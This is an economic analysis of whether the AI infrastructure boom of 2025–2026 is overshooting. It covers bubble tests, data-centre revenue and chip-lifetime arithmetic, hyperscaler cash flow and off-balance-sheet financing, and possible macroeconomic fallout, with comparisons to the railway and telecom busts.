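A regulator who waited for either test to signal a bubble would have acted too late to prevent most of the overbuilding of telecom networks. By December 1999, carriers had been building rapidly for about three years, and the Nasdaq was only three months from its peak.

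The adjusted test finds no explosive prices in the AI rally from 2020 to 2025. Chen and colleagues got the same result when they left out each measure in turn, used older values of the measures, and estimated the original relationship over 121 periods. But when they tested seven large technology companies separately, Tesla and Apple still showed some signs of explosive prices.

The adjustment has a serious weakness, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge. High share prices can encourage companies to invest in technology and apply for patents, and the test then treats part of the bubble as technological progress and removes it. The evidence is strong when the test still finds a bubble, as it does for 1999, but a negative result may mean either that there was no bubble or that the adjustment hid it.

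This is especially awkward for AI, because part of the question is whether companies have invested too much. If high share prices led them to build far too many data centres, the extra computers would count in the adjusted test as a reason for share prices to be high. The test cannot help settle the question, because it is based on the assumption that investment is a sign of real value.

Chen and colleagues also found that the relationship between share prices and their three measures was unstable in both periods, so predictions based on it may be unreliable. Their data end before the sell-off of late 2026, which is not proof of an earlier bubble. An index of semiconductor shares fell by 17 per cent in the week of 20 November, and 金融界 reports that Nvidia lost 34 per cent between the start of the fourth quarter and about the start of December.

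### Looking for bubbles in one part of AI at a time

Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, argue that asking whether AI as a whole is a bubble is the wrong question. They divide it into chips, cloud computing, data centres and power, AI models, applications, agents and start-ups. For each part, they propose checking several kinds of evidence:

- whether expected profits can justify the price
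- whether prices are accelerating, using the Phillips, Shi and Yu test among others
- whether there are signs of hype, such as excited news coverage or a rush to issue shares
- whether spending on equipment is likely to pay for itself

Another price test looks for prices that rise faster than exponentially, with ups and downs that become more frequent. Its supporters see this pattern as a sign that buyers are copying one another. A newer version also measures hype in written text.

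Using several tests for bubbles makes sense because each has a different weakness. Estimates of what a share is worth, for example, are very sensitive to expected growth. Suppose a company will pay a dividend of $5 a share next year, investors require a return of 8 per cent, and the share costs $150. That price is justified if dividends grow by about 4.7 per cent a year indefinitely, but if they grow by 4 per cent, the share is worth only $125.

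| Expected growth for ever | Value of the share | Verdict at a price of $150 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | $100 | 50% too expensive |
| 4% a year | $125 | 20% too expensive |
| 5% a year | $167 | 10% too cheap |

Nobody can forecast an AI company's long-term growth to within a percentage point, so an analyst who finds a share overpriced may have discovered a bubble or made a poor forecast. Combining methods helps less if they share a weakness. For example, a test for acceleration and a measure of excited news coverage could both raise false alarms about a technology that really is improving quickly.

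In May 2026 Wang and Chen concluded that AI is a real technological revolution with "localized bubble dynamics". They are most worried about highly valued private companies that develop AI models, application companies with thin profits, and speculative data-centre projects. They think the largest listed suppliers of AI infrastructure are much better supported by actual revenue, such as Nvidia's $75.2 billion from data centres in one quarter. These conclusions are judgements based on existing evidence, because Wang and Chen propose a way to run the combined tests but do not report results from them.

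Their conclusion is compatible with Chen and colleagues' findings. The adjusted test needs a long record of market prices, so it covers listed companies. Many of the prices that worry Wang and Chen are for private companies whose shares rarely trade, so a test of the Nasdaq could miss even a very large bubble among AI start-ups.

Nvidia's revenue is weaker evidence against a bubble than it looks, because it comes from the AI build-out itself. Lucent and Corning also had real customers in 2000, but lost many of them when telecom carriers stopped building networks.

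Even with a reliable warning of a crash, investors would not know exactly what to do. Wang and Chen cite earlier research by Robin Greenwood and others, who found that after an industry's shares rise sharply, a crash becomes more likely but average returns are not necessarily lower. For example, an investor might hold equal amounts in ten industries whose shares have doubled. If shares in five of them fall by 50 per cent over the next two years and shares in the other five rise by 70 per cent, the investor still makes 10 per cent.

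## Whether the AI boom is overshooting: the evidence at the end of 2026

At the end of 2026, the AI data centres already running have plenty of customers. The doubt is about the ones that companies have ordered for the next two years. The industry's revenue would have to grow to about 2.7 times its present level to pay for those as well. Most of the largest builders are spending more cash than they take in, so they rely more on lenders and shareholders than they did a year ago.

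### Demand for the data centres already running

Warren and Gildea estimate that AI infrastructure brings in 143 per cent of the yearly cost of the data centres now in service. If that is right, the industry has not yet overshot in the strict sense, because its installed capital earns more than it costs. The cloud companies' results for the third quarter of 2026 also suggest this. The table uses figures from 王 (2026), *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*, a Chinese news report on the results.

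| Cloud business | Quarterly revenue | Growth over a year |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | $46.0 billion | 39% |
| Microsoft Azure | $33.2 billion | 48% |
| Google Cloud | $30.7 billion | 103% |
| All three | $109.9 billion | 56% |

AWS was growing at its fastest rate in almost five years, and Microsoft expected Azure's growth to speed up again. Part of Google's growth came from selling its own AI chips to other companies rather than from renting out computing.

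Customers are queueing for capacity, and some order books run to 2028, according to 钛媒体's *谷歌暴跌、亚马逊失血、微软发债* (2026). Telecom carriers also said in 2001 that most of their routes were nearly full, but they could fairly quickly light unused (dark) fibre in the same cables. A cloud company that has run out of chips has no obvious equivalent to that spare capacity.

Full order books can still exaggerate demand. The BIS's *Progress and peril* (2026), the opening chapter of its annual report, warns that shortages may make overinvestment worse, because firms sign long contracts to secure future capacity and remain bound by them if demand is lower than expected. A company that needs 1,000 chips might also reserve 1,000 from each of two cloud companies to be safe.

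### OpenAI, Anthropic and whose money it is

OpenAI's recent results are less encouraging. Its annualised revenue was reportedly about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20 per cent below its target (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*). Revenue had grown by 50 per cent between the second and third quarters (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*).

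The stall in OpenAI's revenue growth is weak evidence that demand for AI as a whole has stalled. Early users disliked OpenAI's latest model, and the company's competitors are doing well. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter, compared with OpenAI's $10 billion, according to 中财网's *OpenAI收入增长停滞 Anthropic展现盈利潜力* (2026), though some of the gap arises because the two companies count sales through cloud providers differently. Anthropic also made an adjusted operating profit of 15 per cent of revenue.

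OpenAI's trouble matters more for the companies building its data centres. It has committed to spending about $750 billion on computing by the end of 2029. Spread evenly over the next three years or so, that is roughly $240 billion a year, nearly five times its annualised revenue. It had $130 billion on its balance sheet, by Forlini's account, and expected to use $45 billion of cash in 2026. It can therefore sustain its present spending for some time, but it cannot meet those commitments without much more revenue or outside money.

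OpenAI's losses also make the 143 per cent less reassuring. A data centre's owner counts rent from an AI developer as revenue, even if the developer pays it with money raised from investors. On 中财网's adjusted figures, OpenAI lost about $1.09 for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter, so customers' payments covered less than half of its spending. If 30 per cent of all AI infrastructure revenue ultimately came from investors, the rest would only just cover the cost of the data centres now running.

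Investors often fund a young company's losses, and customers may come later. But if investors phased out this funding, demand would fall even with AI use unchanged.

### What the next two years require

Warren and Gildea calculate that revenue must grow by 64 per cent a year to cover the data centres that companies have committed to for the next two years. At that rate, revenue would reach about 2.7 times its current level after two years. Because revenue now exceeds cost by 43 per cent, this implies that the yearly cost is on course to rise almost fourfold.

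| Yearly growth in revenue | Share of yearly cost covered after two years |
|---|---|
| 20% | 54% |
| 40% | 73% |
| 56% | 90% |
| 64% | 100% |
| 80% | 120% |

If AI revenue grew by 56 per cent, the combined growth rate of the three cloud businesses, the owners would be about a tenth short. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon told investors AWS could grow by more than 40 per cent in both 2027 and 2028. If AI revenue grew by only 40 per cent, the shortfall would be more than a quarter. AI revenue is probably growing faster than total cloud revenue, though, because the total includes older services such as website hosting.

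Companies can also still cancel orders for undelivered chips. If they cancelled enough to cut the planned increase in yearly cost by a third, revenue would need to grow by only 42 per cent a year. That would protect data-centre owners, but chip makers would lose the sales.

### Chips that last three years and chips that last six

Any estimate of a data centre's yearly cost depends on how long its chips stay useful. Van Nieuwerburgh's 200-megawatt campus, for example, costs $8.2 billion, of which $5.6 billion is computing equipment and $2.6 billion is the building and its power supply.

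Suppose the owner needs a 10 per cent return, the building and power supply last 20 years, and electricity, staff and repairs cost $300 million a year. The owner has to recover the cost of each asset before it wears out, much as a borrower repays a mortgage in equal instalments. If an asset lasts *n* years and the required return is *r*, the instalment is

yearly payment = cost × *r* ÷ [1 − (1 + *r*)<sup>−*n*</sup>]

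For the building and power supply, this comes to $305 million a year. Running costs bring the total to $605 million, whatever happens to the chips.

| Life of the equipment | Equipment ($ million a year) | Everything else ($ million a year) | Total ($ million a year) | Revenue coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 2,252 | 605 | 2,857 | 95% |
| 4 years | 1,767 | 605 | 2,372 | 114% |
| 6 years | 1,286 | 605 | 1,891 | 143% |

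The last column assumes that the 143 per cent estimate is based on a six-year life and that this campus is typical. On those assumptions, the same revenue gives the industry a healthy surplus with six-year chips and a loss with three-year chips. The break-even life is about three years and three months. If the estimate already assumes a shorter life, the industry has more room for error.

Rental prices point to a similar conclusion. According to Van Nieuwerburgh, a rack holds 72 chips and draws about 100 kilowatts, so the campus would have roughly 100,000 AI chips. If customers rent them 80 per cent of the time, the owner needs to charge about $2.68 an hour per chip to break even if the chips last six years, $3.36 if they last four and $4.04 if they last three. Wachter and Wachter note that SpaceX's share prospectus of May 2026 used a rate of $3.33 an hour. At that rate, six-year chips are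 profitable, four-year chips roughly break even and three-year chips lose money. This is only a rough check, because rents vary a great deal between types of chip.

Companies and economists disagree about how long AI equipment remains useful. Alphabet told investors that its servers and networking equipment generally have useful lives of six years, while Wachter and Wachter assume four. Both could be right, because a chip can work for six years and earn most of its money in the first three. Suppose a chip's earnings, after power and building costs, fall by 20 per cent a year as better chips arrive. To pay for itself over six years, it must earn as much in its first year as a chip with steady earnings that pays for itself in about three and a half years.

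A chip's useful life also depends on demand. While capacity is short, customers will rent old chips because they can't get new ones. In a glut, they would move to the newest and most efficient chips, and owners would have to switch off old ones sooner. Six-year lives during a shortage are therefore not good evidence of six-year lives after it. A glut would also raise the yearly cost of owning chips at the same time as it reduced revenue.

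Railway track could still be used if traffic took decades to arrive. If AI's customers arrived five years late, only the building and the power connection would still be worth much, and those make up less than a third of this campus's cost.

### What productivity gain would justify the spending

Wachter and Wachter reach their estimate that AI has made the industry about 2.7 times as productive, if companies are investing sensibly, in four steps:

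1. The five largest companies spent $155 billion in 2022. Wachter and Wachter assume that this only replaced what had worn out, and that the capital loses a quarter of its value each year. The companies therefore owned $155 billion ÷ 0.25, or $620 billion of capital.
2. Actual and projected spending from 2024 to 2027 adds up to $2,452 billion.
3. If AI makes the industry *m* times as productive, companies will want *m* times as much capital. In the first year they replace what has worn out and buy all the extra capital. In each of the next three years they replace a quarter of the larger stock.
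4. Total spending over the four years is therefore

$620 billion × [0.25 + (*m* − 1) + 3 × 0.25*m*]

Setting this equal to $2,452 billion gives the 2.7. The companies would then own about $1,670 billion of capital.

The answer depends less on how long chips last than the coverage estimate does. In the same formula, *m* is 2.3 if chips last six years and 3.0 if they last three.

Wachter and Wachter assume that investors require a 15 per cent return on AI capital. With depreciation of 25 per cent, $1,670 billion of capital has to bring in about $670 billion a year after paying for staff and electricity. The three cloud businesses' total revenue is about $440 billion a year before those expenses, and much of it has nothing to do with AI. This comparison leaves out some AI income, because companies such as Meta earn their return through better advertising instead of cloud sales, but AI income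 is clearly still far below the required level.

The method's weakness is still that it assumes companies are right. If they bought twice as many chips by mistake, the formula would give a larger productivity gain. Wachter and Wachter accept this, and also accept that companies may overinvest because each hopes to win most of the market.

To see how much such a race could matter, they repeat the calculation for each company as if it were the only one building.

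| Company | Implied rise in productivity |
|---|---|
| Amazon | 2.0 times |
| Meta | 2.5 times |
| Alphabet | 3.1 times |
| Microsoft | 3.6 times |
| Oracle | 6.1 times |

Every company's spending implies a large gain, so the result does not depend on one reckless company. But the companies are racing each other. Five companies could each reasonably expect to triple their business if the others failed, but they cannot all be right. Oracle's figure is particularly hard to take as a measure of the technology, because Oracle uses much the same technology as the others.

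Independent estimates of AI's productivity are much lower. Wachter and Wachter's 2.7-fold gain would add 5 per cent to American GDP. They contrast this with a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who added up the tasks that AI could do and expected total factor productivity to rise by only about 0.7 per cent over ten years. AI has improved greatly since then, so Acemoglu's figure is probably too low. But the 5 per cent figure is based on what companies have spent, not on anything they have produced.

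In the same model, spending could collapse without an overshoot. Suppose the companies are right about the 2.7-fold gain but no further breakthrough follows by 2030. They would then need only to replace worn-out equipment, and investment would settle at about $441 billion a year, 60 per cent below the $1,090 billion projected for 2027. Telecom companies cut their spending by the same percentage between 2000 and 2002.

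### Paying for the build-out

*Free cash flow* is the cash a company's business generates minus its capital spending. In the third quarter of 2026 it was negative at three of the four largest builders. The capital spending figures in the table come from Fitzgerald, who includes some leases, and from 王.

| Company | Capital spending ($ billion) | Free cash flow ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78.7 | −33.5 |
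| Alphabet | 51.4 | −9.1 |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | 18.6 |
| Meta | 34.9 | −2.1 |

Some of this is temporary. Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion European fine and built up a stock of chips to sell, while Microsoft spent less than planned because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. But over a full year, the four companies' combined free cash flow fell from $209 billion to $62 billion. The rating agency S&P expects six large builders to have negative free operating cash flow in both 2026 and 2027, and to recover only by 2029.

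A company pays for a data centre before it can rent it out, so negative cash flow does not mean that the investment has failed. But the company may then have to convince outside investors to fund it. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027, about $270 billion more than in 2026. The cash from their businesses would have to grow by the same amount to keep free cash flow from falling.

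Outside investors already pay for much of the construction. Van Nieuwerburgh cites a Morgan Stanley projection that they will provide more than half of $2.9 trillion of spending between 2025 and 2028. About 60 per cent of the total would be equity, including the hyperscalers' own profits, and 40 per cent would be debt. Most of the debt would be *private credit*, lending by investment funds rather than by banks or through the bond market.

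Borrowing is heavier on individual projects. Meta sold 80 per cent of its Hyperion data centre in Louisiana to the investment firm Blue Owl for about $2.5 billion, and their joint venture then borrowed $27 billion of the project's roughly $30 billion cost. With 90 per cent of the money borrowed, a 10 per cent fall in the project's value would wipe out the owners' stake.

Meta will rent the whole site from 2029 under a series of four-year leases, and it can leave at the end of any of them. If it does, the venture sells the property, and Meta pays the difference if the price is below a guaranteed minimum. For example, if the minimum were $20 billion and the property sold for $12 billion, Meta would owe $8 billion. The lenders are therefore fairly safe as long as Meta is financially sound, and Meta keeps more of the risk than the venture's ownership suggests.

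Accounting rules let Meta leave both the future rent and the guarantee off its balance sheet, although it will have to honour one of them. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that borrowing through the venture will cost over $5 billion more in interest than if Meta had issued the bonds itself. Paying that much to keep a debt off the balance sheet is a bad sign, even if the debt is affordable. Moody's, another rating agency, found that hyperscalers had about $970 billion of lease commitments, of which $660 billion was off their balance sheets.

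Circular deals, in which AI developers buy from their own investors, make the risks harder to trace. The BIS finds that such deals make up a sizeable share of the industry's financing and future revenue. It also warns that companies disclose the terms poorly, and that borrowers may have pledged the same asset to more than one lender. Microsoft and the chip maker AMD, which both sell products that AI developers need, invested in a $26 billion private share sale by Anthropic, according to 中财网.

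| | American railroads before 1873 | Telecom before 2001 | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | More than three-quarters of the money | About $1 trillion in total | About 40% of projected spending from 2025 to 2028 |
| Profits from other businesses | Few | Large at established carriers, none at most new ones | Large at hyperscalers, none at most AI developers |
| Suppliers' support for customers | Not a main source | Loans, such as Lucent's to Winstar | Share purchases tied to orders |
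| What lenders could recover | Track and land | Trenches and fibre | Buildings and power connections, but chips that lose value quickly |

Morgan Stanley projected in 2025 that AI debt would reach a little over $1 trillion by 2028, about what telecom companies owed when the economy was a third as large. But companies have raised their spending plans a great deal since then. Adding the $970 billion of leases to the debt would count some obligations twice, because borrowers often use the rent from leases to repay their lenders.

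The AI boom as a whole therefore has stronger finances than the railroads or telecom did. The danger is concentrated among AI developers, the smaller companies that rent out AI chips, and the construction firms that work for them. The BIS describes the construction firms as financially weak and badly exposed to any cut in the hyperscalers' spending. It also reports that private lending funds have quadrupled their loans to AI and information technology in five years, to about 15 per cent of their portfolios.

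### What a reversal would cost

Furman used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate how different the American economy would be without the boom. He added the excess of data-centre spending over its 2015–2022 trend, an excess that reached 1.3 per cent of GDP by the third quarter of 2026, and assumed that 75 per cent of it went on imports. In the model, the Federal Reserve can raise interest rates in response, which discourages other investment such as housing.

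In this simulation, the build-out alone lowered unemployment by about 0.1 percentage points. Together with the boom in AI shares, which makes households richer and more willing to spend, it raised GDP by about 0.6 per cent and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 points. The build-out and the share boom each contributed about half of the GDP gain.

The model works much the same way in both directions. If the construction boom ended and AI's stock market gains disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second. Furman calls this "nothing resembling a recession".

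A fall in the whole stock market would do more harm. Bivens, in *Too many thoughts on AI driven spending*, supposes that share prices drop from 40 times earnings to 30. Households would lose about $10 trillion in wealth and cut their spending by about 2 per cent of that amount, or $200 billion, roughly 0.65 per cent of GDP. Adding the 0.3 per cent from construction would bring the total to about 1 per cent of GDP. An economy that would otherwise have grown by 2 per cent would slow sharply but probably keep growing.

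The BIS is more worried. It points out that the canal boom, the British railway mania, the boom of the late 1920s and the dot-com boom all attracted more capital than commercial returns could justify, and all ended in recessions. Four famous busts are a poor sample for estimating how likely a boom is to end in recession, and falling investment did not necessarily cause each recession. American electric utilities, for example, were still increasing their spending in 1930 and cut it only once the Depression had set in.

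The BIS's explanation of how the damage could spread is more persuasive than its list. If AI companies failed to repay their debts, lenders might become wary of other borrowers too. Private credit funds lend to many medium-sized firms, and investors in some of these funds already want their money back. Firms that have not invested in AI could then find it hard to borrow. A model in which busts are symmetrical to booms is likely to fail to capture this, because credit can shrink much faster than it grew.

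An end to the boom would also free some resources. Furman finds that construction outside data centres and power has fallen by 13 per cent in a year, after allowing for costs. Lower interest rates and a greater supply of builders would help some of that construction recover, though probably not in time to prevent the first year's losses.

*Are we ready for the AI bubble bursting?* (The Irish Times, 2026) argues that a longer boom would do more harm when it ended. Furman's projection supports this. He estimates that if data-centre spending keeps growing by half a per cent of GDP a year, it will be adding about 0.7 per cent to GDP by the end of 2028, more than twice its present effect.

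### The case that the boom is sound

Companies are building data centres because customers want more computing than they can get. Revenue comfortably covers the cost of the capacity already running, and growth at the largest cloud companies has been speeding up. Most of the investment comes from some of the most profitable companies in history, which can survive a mistake. Van Nieuwerburgh, who is generally cautious, describes an optimistic outcome in which heavy use and better technology give data centres strong and stable income.

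The spending can also pay off even if demand falls short of Amazon's more ambitious targets. Amazon has told investors that AWS could reach $1 trillion in annual revenue within five to ten years. That would take growth of about 40 per cent a year over five years, but only 18 per cent over ten.

The best reply is that current revenue covers the cost of data centres built earlier. Companies have committed to a yearly cost almost four times as high, and a surplus now is weak evidence that customers will pay for that. Telecom carriers also had fast-growing traffic in 1998. Alphabet alone had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, according to Fitzgerald, so it may not be able to adjust quickly if growth slows.

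### The case that it is overshooting

In *Framing the AI Moment, and What We Got Wrong*, Kedrosky (2026) argues that most Western financial bubbles have come from one or more of four forces: government, technology, property and credit. The AI boom involves all four, so he thinks it is comparable perhaps only to the railroads. Governments want national AI industries, developers are building with borrowed money, and each company fears being left behind. Much of the equipment will be out of date within a few years, so the industry has little time to wait for customers.

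Competition could make this worse. Google is taking customers from its rivals with its latest model, and Amazon has released a free one that users like. If AI models become interchangeable, their prices may fall faster than their use grows, as happened with long-distance bandwidth. That would greatly benefit users but not the companies' lenders.

An investor writing for Firstlinks before the scale of 2026 spending was known went further and argued that revenue could never cover the spending. That claim is too strong, because the requirement cited in the article, almost $1 trillion, is about 3 per cent of American GDP, and the companies sell to the whole world.

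The strongest argument against an overshoot is the continuing shortage of computing capacity. People have been predicting a glut for at least a year, yet cloud companies are still turning their spending on capacity into faster growth. If they do overbuild, they can cancel orders, and cheaper computing should attract new uses. Falling prices helped keep the computer industry growing for 35 years.

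On the present figures, a shortfall by the end of 2028 is a serious possibility, because revenue has to grow faster than the three cloud businesses combined are growing. A glut on the scale of telecom's seems less likely, because it would probably take both a sharp slowdown in revenue and a failure to cancel orders in time.

### What would favour one case over the other

Share prices are inconclusive evidence of whether the AI boom is overshooting. Alphabet's shares fell by more than 12 per cent on 29 October, even though its cloud revenue had doubled. Nvidia fell by 8 per cent on 4 December and CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, by 12 per cent, partly because of the news about OpenAI. Investors may have been correcting a bubble or reacting to one company's problems. The observations in the table are more direct evidence of whether the data centres are earning their cost.

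| What to watch | If the boom is sound | If it is overshooting |
|---|---|---|
| AI infrastructure revenue | Grows by about 64% a year or more | Grows more slowly while new data centres keep opening |
| Rents for chips that are four years old | Still cover power, upkeep and part of the purchase price | Fall so low that owners switch the chips off |
| AI developers' computing bills | Customers' payments cover a rising share | New investors and suppliers keep covering the gap |
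| Reserved capacity | Customers use it when it opens | Customers delay, renegotiate or try to sublet it |
| Free cash flow | Recovers while companies keep building | Recovers only because they stop |
| Leases | Tenants renew | Tenants leave and pay for the fall in value |

Companies will report revenue and cash flow every quarter, and rents for old chips should become informative as the large purchases of 2024 and 2025 age. Evidence from the leases will take longer, because Meta, for example, can first leave its Hyperion lease in 2033.
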